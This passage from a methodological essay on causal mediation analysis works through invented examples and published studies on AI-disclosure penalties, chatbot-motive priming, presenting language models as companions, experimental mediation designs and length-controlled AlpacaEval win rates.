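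The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which groups questions by how strongly their answers correlate. The 17 questions about trust and the three beliefs formed four groups, one for each concept. This makes it less likely that participants answered all the questions from one overall verdict on the director. The analysis does not show how closely the beliefs are related, because the researchers used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors behind the groups uncorrelated. It also does not show which belief came first. Questions might also group together because their wording is similar.

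Finally, Schilke and Reimann repeated the experiment and added questions about the director's ability, benevolence and integrity. The results again fitted the proposed chain, and the three beliefs were distinct from these aspects of trustworthiness. The replication makes chance a less likely explanation for the original pattern. But it cannot rule out a halo effect or a hidden common cause, because either would probably recur in a second study with the same design.

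Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that their design does not identify the causal order of the beliefs. They randomized disclosure but only measured typicality, commitment and authenticity, and they describe the paths from typicality to the other two as correlational.

### Post-treatment confounding

Even if the chain is right, it creates a new problem for estimating the indirect effect through commitment alone. Disclosure lowers typicality, and typicality affects both commitment and trust (it could affect trust directly or through authenticity). Typicality therefore confounds the relationship between commitment and trust, and the treatment itself changes typicality. Statisticians call this *post-treatment confounding*. Miles (2022) notes in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that even a well-controlled randomized experiment cannot prevent it.

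Write M₁ for typicality and M₂ for commitment. The indirect effect through commitment compares trust under disclosure with trust in an imagined situation where disclosure stays in place but each person's view of the director's commitment is what it would have been without disclosure. Trust in that situation is:

Y(1, M₁(1), M₂(0, M₁(0)))

This expression gives the same person two judgments of typicality at once. Her trust depends on M₁(1), her judgment with disclosure, while her belief about commitment depends on M₁(0), her judgment without it. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) gives this conflict as the reason researchers cannot identify the effect without restrictive extra assumptions.

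An invented example shows how much can remain unknown. Participants call the director's practices typical or atypical, and they think him committed or uncommitted:

- Without disclosure, 80% call his practices typical. With disclosure, 50% do.
- Of those who call his practices typical, 80% think him committed. Of the others, 20% do. Disclosure does not change these percentages.
- Trust is 3 for anyone who finds his practices typical or thinks him committed, and 2 for everyone else.

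Mean trust is 2 + 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.84 without disclosure and 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.60 with it, so the total effect is −0.24.

Under disclosure, commitment matters only to the 50% who find the practices atypical. Some of them would have found the practices typical without disclosure. If these people held the beliefs about commitment that they would have had without disclosure, their chance of thinking the director committed would rise from 20% to 80%, and their trust would therefore rise by 0.6 on average. The indirect effect therefore depends on how many such people there are.

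In this example, disclosure lowers the share of participants who call the practices typical from 80% to 50%. If disclosure never makes the practices seem more typical, it changes the minds of 30% of all participants, and the indirect effect is −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18. But the share would fall by the same amount if disclosure persuaded 20% of participants that the practices are typical and 50% that they are not. The indirect effect would then be −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30. The rest of the total effect is −0.06 in the first case and +0.06 in the second. Both cases produce the same data, even if every answer is accurate and there are no hidden confounders.

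The two simplest analyses give wrong answers. If the researcher ignores typicality, the estimated indirect effect is −0.14. If she controls for typicality in both regressions, the estimate is zero, because disclosure changes commitment only by changing typicality.

She can get a single answer by assuming that disclosure never makes a practice seem more typical, or that all the relationships are linear with no interactions. In the linear case, she leaves typicality out of the regression for commitment but includes it in the regression for trust, then multiplies the slope from disclosure to commitment by the slope from commitment to trust. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) describes the restrictions needed for such an answer as strong.

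### Joint and interventional effects

A researcher can avoid the problem by asking how much of the penalty passes through all the measured beliefs together. The *joint indirect effect* switches all of them at once. With two beliefs, it is:

E[Y(1, M₁(1), M₂(1)) − Y(1, M₁(0), M₂(0))]

The joint effect doesn't require anyone to hold two judgments of typicality. In the invented example, it is the full −0.24, because disclosure affects trust only through typicality and commitment. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the order of the beliefs. Jérolon and colleagues show that it can also be estimated when the beliefs share a hidden cause, provided that this cause doesn't affect the outcome in any other way.

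Estimating the joint effect still requires sequential ignorability for the beliefs as a set, including the cross-world part of that assumption. If disclosure also changed how capable the director seemed, and perceived capability affected both commitment and trust, leaving it out of the set would again cause post-treatment confounding. A company would also learn from the joint effect only that the beliefs matter, not which one to change, so it would not know whether to present AI use as normal or to show that the director had put effort into the letter.

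If the order of the beliefs is known, researchers can divide the joint effect further. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, separate the part that runs through the later belief alone from everything that starts with the earlier one. In the example, the whole −0.24 starts with typicality, and they do not divide it into what typicality does directly and what it does by changing commitment. Daniel and colleagues try to divide the effect fully into four routes, which requires stronger assumptions. They find that even with two beliefs in a known order, there are 24 ways to split the total effect, because each interaction can count toward different routes.

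Researchers can estimate a separate *interventional indirect effect* for each belief without making a cross-world assumption. To calculate the effect through commitment, the researcher keeps disclosure in place and imagines giving each participant a belief about commitment drawn at random, first from the beliefs people hold with disclosure and then from those they hold without it. The effect is the difference in average trust between the two cases. It can still be estimated if typicality confounds commitment and trust, as long as the researcher has measured typicality.

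In the example, 50% of participants think the director committed when there is disclosure, and 68% think so when there is none. Under disclosure, commitment matters to half of the participants, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.68) = −0.09. This is half of the smallest possible natural indirect effect, −0.18.

The interventional direct effect in the example is about −0.10. The two effects add up to −0.19, not the total of −0.24, because drawing commitment at random breaks its link with typicality. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2016) changed the definitions so that the parts add up to the total, even when the order of the mediators is unknown or they have hidden common causes. The parts are a direct effect, one effect through each mediator, and an effect that arises from the dependence between mediators.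 In the example, the direct effect is zero, and the others are −0.10 through typicality, −0.09 through commitment and −0.05 from their dependence.

Miles argues that a true measure of mediation should be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect. In the earlier example about care, the interventional effect was not zero even though no individual had an indirect effect. Researchers can rule this out by making stronger assumptions, but most of the ones he considers would also identify the natural effect, so the interventional effect would lose its main advantage.

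Interventional effects can also be small for the belief that starts a chain. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) explains that the interventional effect through one mediator includes every path into that mediator but only the direct path from it to the outcome. In a linear model without interactions, this effect equals the product from the parallel model. In Schilke and Reimann's experiment, typicality had a slope of only 0.02 in that model, so its interventional effect would be close to zero even if it set off the whole loss of trust.

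Schilke and Reimann suggest that presenting AI use as normal could reduce the penalty. Doing so could restore trust by making the director seem more committed and authentic if their chain is right, but it would not affect trust if typicality is only a by-product. They call for experiments that manipulate each belief independently, which could show which explanation is correct.

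## Randomizing the belief itself

A researcher who suspects that beliefs about care lower the ratings of AI-labeled texts can try to set those beliefs herself. She might randomly tell half of the raters that the author spent three hours on a text, and the other half that the author spent ten minutes. If the first group rates the text higher, leniency can't be the reason, because she assigned the statements at random. Nor can a halo, because the raters read the statement before they had an opinion of the text.

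Such an experiment tests whether the belief changes the rating. It doesn't show how much of the AI label's effect passes through the belief, because the label plays no part in it. To find that out, researchers have to combine it with an experiment on the label.

### The experimental causal chain

The simplest combination is two separate experiments, one that randomizes the label and measures the belief, and another that randomizes the belief and measures the rating. If the AI label lowers perceived care, and lower perceived care lowers ratings, the researcher concludes that the label lowers ratings through perceived care. Spencer, Zanna and Fong recommended this *experimental causal chain* to psychologists in 2005, arguing that it is often more effective than mediation analysis.

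The chain would have shown that care has no influence on quality in the invented world. Leniency alone produced a slope of 0.5 between the two ratings there, but the slope would have been zero if a computer had assigned the beliefs about care at random.

Even so, as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out, the chain generally fails to identify the indirect effect. The reason is the one in the earlier example, where the label changed beliefs about care only among raters who ignored care. With rounder numbers, the two kinds of rater look like this:

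| Raters | Label's effect on the belief | Effect of one point of belief on the rating | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two experiments would find the averages in the last row, −1 and 0.5. Their product is −0.5, but the true average indirect effect is zero.

Write aᵢ for the label's effect on rater i's belief and bᵢ for the effect of a point of belief on her rating. Then:

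average of aᵢbᵢ = (average of aᵢ) × (average of bᵢ) + Cov(aᵢ, bᵢ)

In this case the covariance is +0.5, which cancels the −0.5. Neither experiment can estimate the covariance, even with more raters, because each measures only an average. The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated indirect effect. If a is 3 and b is −1 for half of the raters, and a is −1 and b is 2 for the rest, both averages are positive (1 and 0.5), but the average indirect effect is −2.5.

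A researcher can correct the estimate if she can tell the groups apart beforehand. She might ask raters whether they consider effort when they judge writing, run both experiments within each group, multiply the two effects for each group, and then average the results. In the invented example, this gives zero for each half. The estimate could still be wrong if effects vary within the groups.

The slope from the second experiment also may not apply to AI-labeled texts if that experiment used only human-labeled ones, or to the first experiment's raters if it recruited different kinds of people. In the discussion printed with Imai and colleagues' paper, VanderWeele and Emsley defend combining separate trials because it is easier than the alternatives and can use published data, but they list strong assumptions for it, including cross-world independence. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal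 Mechanisms*, likewise describes the chain as replacing sequential ignorability with other untestable assumptions.

### Four designs that link the experiments

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto proposed four designs that link the two experiments more closely. All of them aim at the natural indirect effect.

| Design | Steps | Assumptions beyond random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Split the raters at random. Assign only the label in one group, and both the label and the belief in the other. | Consistency; no interaction for any rater | Point estimate, or bounds if there may be an interaction |
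| Parallel encouragement | Do the same, but nudge the belief up, down or not at all instead of setting it. Measure the belief that results. | The nudge affects ratings only through the belief and never backfires | Bounds |
| Crossover | Assign a label and record the belief and rating. Then switch the label, hold the belief at its recorded value, and record a new rating. | Consistency; no carry-over between rounds | Point estimate |
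| Crossover encouragement | Start with the same first round. Then switch the label and nudge some raters, chosen at random, toward their first belief. Record the belief and rating again. | Consistency; no carry-over; the nudge never backfires | Point estimate, but only for raters whom the nudge influences |

*Consistency* means that a rater gives the same rating whether she formed a belief herself or the researcher gave it to her. Without it, researchers can't use the assigned beliefs to learn how the label affects ratings.

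**The parallel design** estimates the indirect effect by subtraction. The first group gives the label's total effect. The second group gives the label's effect among raters assigned the same belief, averaged over the assigned beliefs. In the invented study of 400 raters, these effects would be −0.6 and −0.2, so the indirect effect would be −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4.

The design also gives the right answer in the case with two kinds of rater, because it subtracts averages instead of multiplying them. If the label has no direct effect in that case, it changes no ratings in either group, so the difference is 0 − 0 = 0.

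The subtraction is valid only if a change in belief has the same effect on a rater's answer under both labels, for every rater and not just on average. Imai and colleagues give a counterexample, adapted here to ratings. Raters can only approve or reject a text. Half of them believe that an AI's text is careful and a person's is careless, and they approve of careful texts from an AI but careless ones from a person. The other half have the opposite beliefs and the opposite tastes.

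Everyone then approves under either label. When the researcher assigns the belief, half of the raters approve in every combination of label and belief. The label makes no average difference in either group, so the formula gives an indirect effect of zero. But if raters who saw the AI label held the beliefs they would have had under the human label, all of them would reject the text, so the true indirect effect under the AI label is 100 percentage points. A researcher can test whether the belief has the same average effect under both labels, but this population would pass.

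If she does not want to rule out an interaction, she can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest indirect effects compatible with the data. This works only if the rating scale has a minimum and a maximum.

**The parallel encouragement design** suits beliefs that researchers can influence but not set. For example, a rater may read that an author spent three hours on a text and not believe it. Researchers therefore treat the statement as a nudge and measure what the rater believes afterwards. The design requires that the nudge never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from the one intended. In one of the paper's examples, researchers try to raise people's anxiety by having them write about a frightening experience, but the writing can relieve anxiety instead. A claim that a chatbot worked hard on a poem could also backfire if readers found it absurd and concluded that the author was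 dishonest as well as careless.

To compare the designs, Imai and colleagues started from an experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on attitudes to immigration. A negative news story with a picture of a Latino man raised the share of anxious readers from 33% to 60% and the share opposed to immigration from 64% to 82%. Imai and colleagues could not tell from the published averages how much of the opposition came from anxiety, so they simulated a population that matched those averages and calculated what each design could have shown about anxiety's role.

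| What the design could show | Indirect effect with the negative story | Indirect effect with the other stories |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the simulation | 0.301 | −0.045 |
| Bounds, randomizing the story only | −0.175 to 0.825 | −0.642 to 0.359 |
| Bounds, parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 | −0.362 to 0.358 |
| Bounds, parallel encouragement design | 0.026 to 0.718 | −0.403 to 0.359 |

When both variables have only two values, randomizing the treatment alone always leaves zero within the bounds. Here the two parallel designs show that the first indirect effect is positive, but its size remains very uncertain. These bounds assume an unlimited sample, so a real study would have to account for chance error as well.

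**The crossover design** is meant to measure Y(1, M(0)), a rating that no rater gives in an ordinary experiment. A rater first sees the human label and reports her belief. She then sees the AI label while the researcher keeps that belief in place. If ratings averaged 4.7 in this second round and 4.3 among raters who saw the AI label first, the indirect effect would be 4.3 − 4.7 = −0.4.

The first round must not affect the second, which is hard to ensure when someone judges the same text twice. Imai and colleagues suggest a partial test, which involves not manipulating the belief for some raters in the second round and comparing their ratings with those of people who saw the same label in the first round. A long gap between rounds also helps. Hainmueller and Hiscox ran a survey on immigration in two waves about two weeks apart, and the first wave had little effect on the second.

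The paper's most convincing example of a crossover concerns job applications. A researcher collects real résumés from Black applicants and sends some to employers unchanged and others with white-sounding names. The qualifications stay the same, and no employer sees both versions of a résumé. But a researcher can't transfer a belief about care to another label by changing a name, because the belief exists only in the reader's mind, while qualifications are written on the résumé.

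### Three threats that remain

Bullock, Green and Ha described three threats to experimental mediation in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* First, an attempt to change one belief may change others. Second, a manipulation shows the belief's effect only among people whose belief it changes, and the label may influence different people. Third, effects can vary between people in ways that make the product of averages misleading, as in the case with two kinds of rater.

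The four designs only partly address these threats. For the first threat, Imai and colleagues recommend manipulations that people don't notice. They cite a bargaining experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the brain. Every participant wore the same device, and none knew whether it was active. Researchers can hardly change a rater's belief about a text without the rater noticing, because they usually have to tell the rater something.

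On the second threat, the encouragement designs define an effect only for the people the nudge influences. Carlo Berzuini objected in the published discussion that the same person might respond to a nudge one day and not another. The estimate would then describe whoever happened to respond during the study rather than a stable group.

The parallel design reduces the third threat because it does not multiply averages, but it requires assuming that the treatment and the mediator do not interact for any rater. Imai and colleagues suggest splitting raters by characteristics that predict this interaction and running the design within each group.

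More generally, they reply that untestable assumptions are common in medicine and social science, and that few studies would remain if we rejected every one that relied on them. They prefer to calculate bounds and test how far a result depends on each assumption. They also argue that researchers who adopt these designs lose only statistical power.

The loss of power can be large. Suppose the researcher in the invented study splits her 400 raters equally between the two parts of a parallel design, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 throughout. Each part estimates the label's effect with a standard error of about 0.20, so the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28. The 95% interval around the indirect effect of −0.4 would be −0.95 to +0.15. With the same number of raters, the product of regression slopes had an interval of −0.55 to −0.25. The parallel design would need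 about 13 times as many raters, or roughly 5,000, to produce an interval that narrow. However, the regression interval is trustworthy only if nothing confounds the belief and the rating.

Fabrizia Mealli raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. She argued that how a person would respond to a treatment is part of who that person is, so it is rarely credible that an action strong enough to change that response has no other effects. She found the designs most convincing when the researcher does not manipulate people directly, as with résumés.

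The first threat is probably the most serious for studies of raters. Larger samples and separate subgroups can reduce the other two, but they do not stop people from drawing several conclusions from one statement.

### What else a statement tells the rater

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) studies this problem in surveys that describe imaginary situations. For example, calling a country a democracy also changes where people think it is. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* if they lead people to different beliefs about the feature of interest but the same beliefs about the background. Otherwise, the difference in answers may not be the effect of the belief the researcher meant to change.

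Suppose a researcher tells some users that a chatbot cares about them. They may also conclude that it is more capable, or that it comes from an expensive product:

```
statement → "it cares" → rating
statement → "it is capable" or "it is expensive" → rating
```

An effect on the rating could then come from any of these beliefs. An additional belief is not a problem if it results from the belief under study. For example, if people think a chatbot is more helpful because they think it cares, any effect of perceived helpfulness on the rating is part of the total effect of believing that the chatbot cares. A conclusion about price that people draw directly from the statement is a problem, because its effect on the rating doesn't come from the belief that the chatbot cares.

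*Placebo questions* can reveal such conclusions. The researcher asks about a background fact that the statement might suggest but that a chatbot's caring could not cause, such as the subscription price, the size of the company or the year of release. If people who read different statements give different answers, the statements are not equivalent. Perceived helpfulness would be a poor placebo question because caring could plausibly affect it. Similar answers are reassuring only about the facts asked about, and only if the sample is large enough to detect a difference.

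The researcher can also give everyone the same background facts, for example that the chatbot costs $10 a month and runs on a named model. Dafoe and colleagues found that this makes people's beliefs more alike about the stated facts and closely related ones, but not about others. Adding facts can also change the research question, because the effect of caring in a $10 chatbot from a well-known company may differ from its effect in a chatbot users know nothing about.

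Researchers can also tell raters that chance decided the feature of interest. For example, they could say that a magazine drew lots to decide whether a writer would have ten minutes or three hours. Raters would then have no reason to think that the writer with three hours was more talented or better paid. Dafoe and colleagues found that such descriptions can reduce differences in all background beliefs. However, raters have to believe the story about the lottery, and they may judge time that a writer received by chance differently from time she chose to spend.

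These checks don't replace a *manipulation check*, which tests whether the statement changed the intended belief. If it didn't, an unchanged rating provides little evidence about whether the belief matters. But a successful manipulation check doesn't rule out that the statement changed other beliefs too.

### Telling users that a chatbot cares

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to set users' beliefs about a mental health chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. They randomly split 310 people into three groups, as MIT News describes in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and the third that it would try to deceive users. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether to recommend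 it to a friend. About half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 and said what they thought its motive was. The table gives average ratings for the 160 people who used GPT-3, grouped first by what the researchers had told them and then by the motive they perceived.

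| Rating of the chatbot | Told: none | Told: manipulative | Told: caring | Perceived: none | Perceived: manipulative | Perceived: caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 4.37 | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 3.67 | 2.94 | 5.42 |
| Effective at giving advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 3.43 | 2.13 | 4.73 |

Only the first three columns compare randomized groups. Telling people that the chatbot cared, rather than that it was manipulative, raised its rating for advice by 0.94 points, with a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7. People who perceived the chatbot as caring rated it 2.60 points higher than people who perceived it as manipulative, a gap almost three times as large. Finding the advice useless may have led some people to decide that the chatbot was manipulative, so the larger gap does not estimate the belief's effect.

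The abstract on the MIT Media Lab's page for the study nevertheless reports the result for people who perceived a caring motive. *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments* warns that this kind of analysis "breaks" the experimental design, because it compares groups that were not randomly assigned.

The perceived motive is more useful as a manipulation check. According to MIT News, 88% of people in the caring group and 79% in the neutral group believed what the researchers told them, but only 44% in the manipulative group did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the manipulative group. Liu told The Tech (2023) that many people in that group said the motive was caring or that there was no motive.

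The published averages support the lower figure. Answers are whole numbers, so a group's average can indicate its size. The averages for people who perceived manipulation fit groups of 16 GPT-3 users and 17 ELIZA users. Even if the researchers had told all 33 to expect manipulation, they would be only about a third of the people who were told that.

The manipulative and neutral groups rated the advice nearly the same (3.58 and 3.65). This doesn't rule out that believing the AI is manipulative lowers ratings, because most people in the manipulative group did not believe it. Liu suggested to MIT News that the warning had instead prompted people to form their own opinion. In terms of the encouragement design, the warning may have moved some people's beliefs in the opposite direction from the one it encouraged.

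With ELIZA, the statements made almost no difference. The ratings for advice were 1.24 in the neutral group, 1.09 in the manipulative group and 1.26 in the caring group. The researchers conclude that the effects were stronger for the more sophisticated chatbot. But the averages imply that only 15 of the 150 ELIZA users perceived a caring motive, although the researchers had told about 50 of them to expect one. Most people who read the caring statement were therefore not convinced by it, so ELIZA's results cannot show how believing it would have affected ratings. The manipulative statement could hardly have lowered ratings already close to the minimum of 1.

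Even with GPT-3, the statement may have worked by changing the conversation. People who expect a caring partner may write more warmly and receive warmer replies, so their ratings would differ partly because they were judging different texts. The researchers describe such a feedback loop. Among GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation, both sides' messages became more negative over time. Among those who perceived caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures, and the users' own messages showed no clear trend. These perceptions were not randomly assigned either, and an unpleasant conversation could have made people suspect manipulation. To separate the statement's effect on people's judgment from its effect on the conversation, researchers could show other people the same finished conversation with different statements about the chatbot's motive.

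The study had no questions about background facts such as price. Two of its questions come close to a placebo test, since a caring motive need not make a chatbot less repetitive or more coherent. The groups did not differ significantly on either, which is some evidence against a general tendency to rate the caring chatbot higher. But with about 53 people per group, the study could easily have missed differences of half a point. People may also have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

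### Videos that present AI as a companion, a tool or a machine

Chen, Kim and colleagues tried harder to keep the background constant in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026). They made three videos, each under five minutes, one presenting language models as companions, one as tools and one as machines. The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and much of the same basic information. In November 2024, each of 470 people watched one video or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

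| Capacities attributed to language models | Companion video | Other groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two scores by about half a point each. The overall effect persisted when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they had heard. Ratings of the physiological capacities, which resemble a placebo question, hardly changed. But nearly everyone rated these capacities at the minimum, so a general tendency to give higher answers might not have shown up in those ratings.

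The videos changed other beliefs too. People who watched the tool video trusted the output of language models more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 versus 4.31). They were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 versus 4.70), perhaps because the tool video included advice on writing prompts.

The companion video combined several messages. Its script compares a language model to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and, in the same sentence, calls the technology "so advanced". A viewer could conclude that the model is caring, clever, or both. Comparing the videos estimates the combined effect of these messages, which is useful to someone deciding how to present AI to the public, but it can't isolate the effect of believing that the model cares.

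In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people to test whether the videos changed behavior. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as how long food takes to reach the stomach, after reading a reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contained contradictions. The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

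The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but the videos had no detectable overall effect on reliance. Agreement with Theta was 76.6% after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% with no video. The one difference in reliance was that when Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups.

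People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models relied on Theta more. Each extra point on that scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing. This is compatible with the absence of an overall effect. If the relation were causal, the half-point increase from the companion video would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. The experiment could not have detected such a change, because even if every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 3.5 points either side. Trust was also lower after the companion video than after the tool video, which could have offset part of the increase in agreement.

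The relation may not be causal, since nobody randomized the perceived capacities within each video group. Some people reported these perceptions after using Theta, which seems to have changed their views. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive score was 5.83 before the questions and 5.41 after them.

Chen and colleagues suggest formal mediation analysis as one way to learn how the videos change beliefs. That analysis would again have to rely on measured beliefs. A researcher could instead make four versions of the companion video, independently varying whether it describes the model as caring and whether it describes the model as advanced. Comparing the versions would separate the effects of the two descriptions, though she would still need placebo questions to find out what else viewers concluded from each.

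## The controlled direct effect, or holding one cause of the rating fixed

A publisher who must label AI-written articles may not need to know how much of the penalty comes from doubts about accuracy. She may only want to know what penalty would remain if every reader knew that the facts were right. That remaining penalty is a *controlled direct effect* (CDE), the average effect of the label when every rater holds the same belief, m:

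CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

In a natural direct effect, by contrast, each rater keeps the belief she would form herself.

### Weaker assumptions, but a different effect for each belief

If a researcher can assign both the label and the belief at random, the difference between two group averages estimates the controlled direct effect, CDE(m). This requires no cross-world assumption, because CDE(m) doesn't involve Y(1, M(0)), a rating that no rater gives.

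If the researcher only measures the belief, she still has to measure everything that confounds the belief and the rating. But she can estimate the controlled direct effect even if the label affects some of those confounders. In the invented example about the managing director, post-treatment confounding by typicality left several possible indirect effects through commitment, but the data fit only one controlled direct effect for each belief about commitment. Disclosure would lower mean trust from 2.8 to 2.5 if everyone thought him uncommitted, but mean trust would be 3 with or without disclosure if everyone thought him committed. The researcher gets these figures by averaging trust for each combination of typicality and commitment, then weighting the averages by how common each view of his typicality is with and without disclosure.

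Researchers often add the mediator to a regression to see whether the treatment's effect disappears. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) warns that this shortcut can give biased estimates. In the invented world where only leniency linked care to quality, the shortcut gave a direct effect of −0.2, but the controlled direct effect was −0.6 at every level of care.

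The controlled direct effect can depend heavily on m. In the earlier version of the invented study where care counted for more under the AI label, the total effect was −0.6, and the controlled direct effect is −1.2 + 0.2m:

| Care fixed for everyone at | CDE | Total effect minus CDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| 4.2, the mean under the AI label | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 5.0, the mean under the human label | −0.20 | −0.40 |
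| 7.0 | +0.20 | −0.80 |

The natural indirect effects in this example are −0.24 and −0.40. The subtraction gives these values only when the researcher fixes care at one of the two group means and the model is linear. With other values of m, the result can be twice the indirect effect or have the opposite sign.

It can also produce an apparent indirect effect where none exists. Suppose the label didn't change perceived care, and everyone rated care 5.0. The total effect would be −0.2. Fixing care at 7 would change the label's effect to +0.2, and subtracting that from the total effect would give −0.4, even though none of the label's effect passes through care.

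### Telling some raters a fact

In a survey, a researcher can try to fix a belief by telling some raters a relevant fact. Suppose that half of the 400 raters see only the label. The others also read that professional fact-checkers found no errors in the text. A computer assigns the AI or human label at random within each half. Invented results might look like this:

| What raters learn | AI label | Human label | Effect of the label |
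|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 4.3 | 4.9 | −0.6 |
| Label and fact check | 4.9 | 5.1 | −0.2 |

If everyone who reads the note believes it, −0.2 is the controlled direct effect with accuracy fixed at "no errors". Political scientists call the difference between the two effects, here −0.6 − (−0.2) = −0.4, the *eliminated effect*. It has two parts:

Total effect − CDE(m) = NIE(1) + [NDE(0) − CDE(m)]

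NIE(1) is the natural indirect effect under the AI label. The part in brackets is the *reference interaction*, which arises when the label's direct effect depends on the belief. Raters may expect more errors from an AI, in which case the note corrects a belief that the label created. Or they may expect the same number of errors from both sources but mind them more in an AI's text, so the label creates no difference in belief for the note to correct. In either case, the publisher can shrink the penalty by publishing the fact check, but she can't conclude that the label made readers doubt the facts, because the four averages fit both explanations.

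Imai and colleagues go further in their parallel design and treat such a difference as an indirect effect, which requires ruling out any interaction. The survey version doesn't require this, but it needs just as many raters.

In this design, raters don't have to report a belief, so being asked about it can't influence their ratings. But the note must affect ratings only through beliefs about accuracy. This requirement would fail if the note suggested that the study is about accuracy and so led raters to give accuracy more weight, which could happen. A manipulation check is still useful, since the label's effect might stay the same only because nobody believed the note.

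Maya Sen used this design to study support for US Supreme Court nominees. Some of the 1,650 participants saw profiles that gave the nominee's party, and the others saw profiles that left it out. The 583 Democrats supported Black nominees more than white ones when the profile left out the party, and this difference was smaller when the profile included it. Many Democrats had probably guessed the party from the nominee's race.

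Tomz and Weeks found that Americans were less willing to support a preemptive strike on a democracy than on a non-democracy, and their mediation analysis suggested that this was partly because democracies seemed less threatening. In a 2016 replication with 1,247 people, half also read that the country wanted nuclear weapons for a regional conflict. Holding the threat fixed in this way should have reduced the effect of the type of government, but that effect more than doubled.

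An interaction could explain this. People who read nothing about the threat may have pictured a country like North Korea, which they found so dangerous that its type of government hardly mattered. Or the original mediation analysis may have been confounded, for example by anxiety, if anxious people both saw more threat and favored a strike. The replication can't distinguish between these explanations, and suggests only that perceived threat is somehow involved in the effect.

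### Answer length in AlpacaEval

AI researchers use the same idea to compare language models whose answers differ in length. The treatment is which model wrote the answer, the mediator is the answer's length, and the outcome is which of two answers wins.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied the controlled direct effect to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer. The average probability is the model's win rate. No human raters take part, and the mediator is the answer's length rather than a belief. A computer can count length exactly, so the problems with reported beliefs don't arise.

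The original win rate depended heavily on length. Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

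The length-controlled figures come from a logistic regression. Call the model A and the baseline B. For instruction x:

Pr(judge prefers A) = logistic[(θ_A − θ_B) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_A − ψ_B) × γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The three terms inside it are:

- **Model:** θ_A − θ_B is A's general advantage over the baseline.
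- **Length:** d is the length of A's answer minus the length of B's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. The slope φ, estimated separately for each model, is the weight that the judge's preferences give to length.
- **Instruction:** γₓ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_A − ψ_B is how strongly A's chances against the baseline depend on that difficulty. Length doesn't cause this difficulty, but including it makes the other estimates more precise.

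To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose that A's general advantage is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and A's predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) = 59%. At equal length it is logistic(−0.4) = 40%, so A would have won mainly because its answer was longer.

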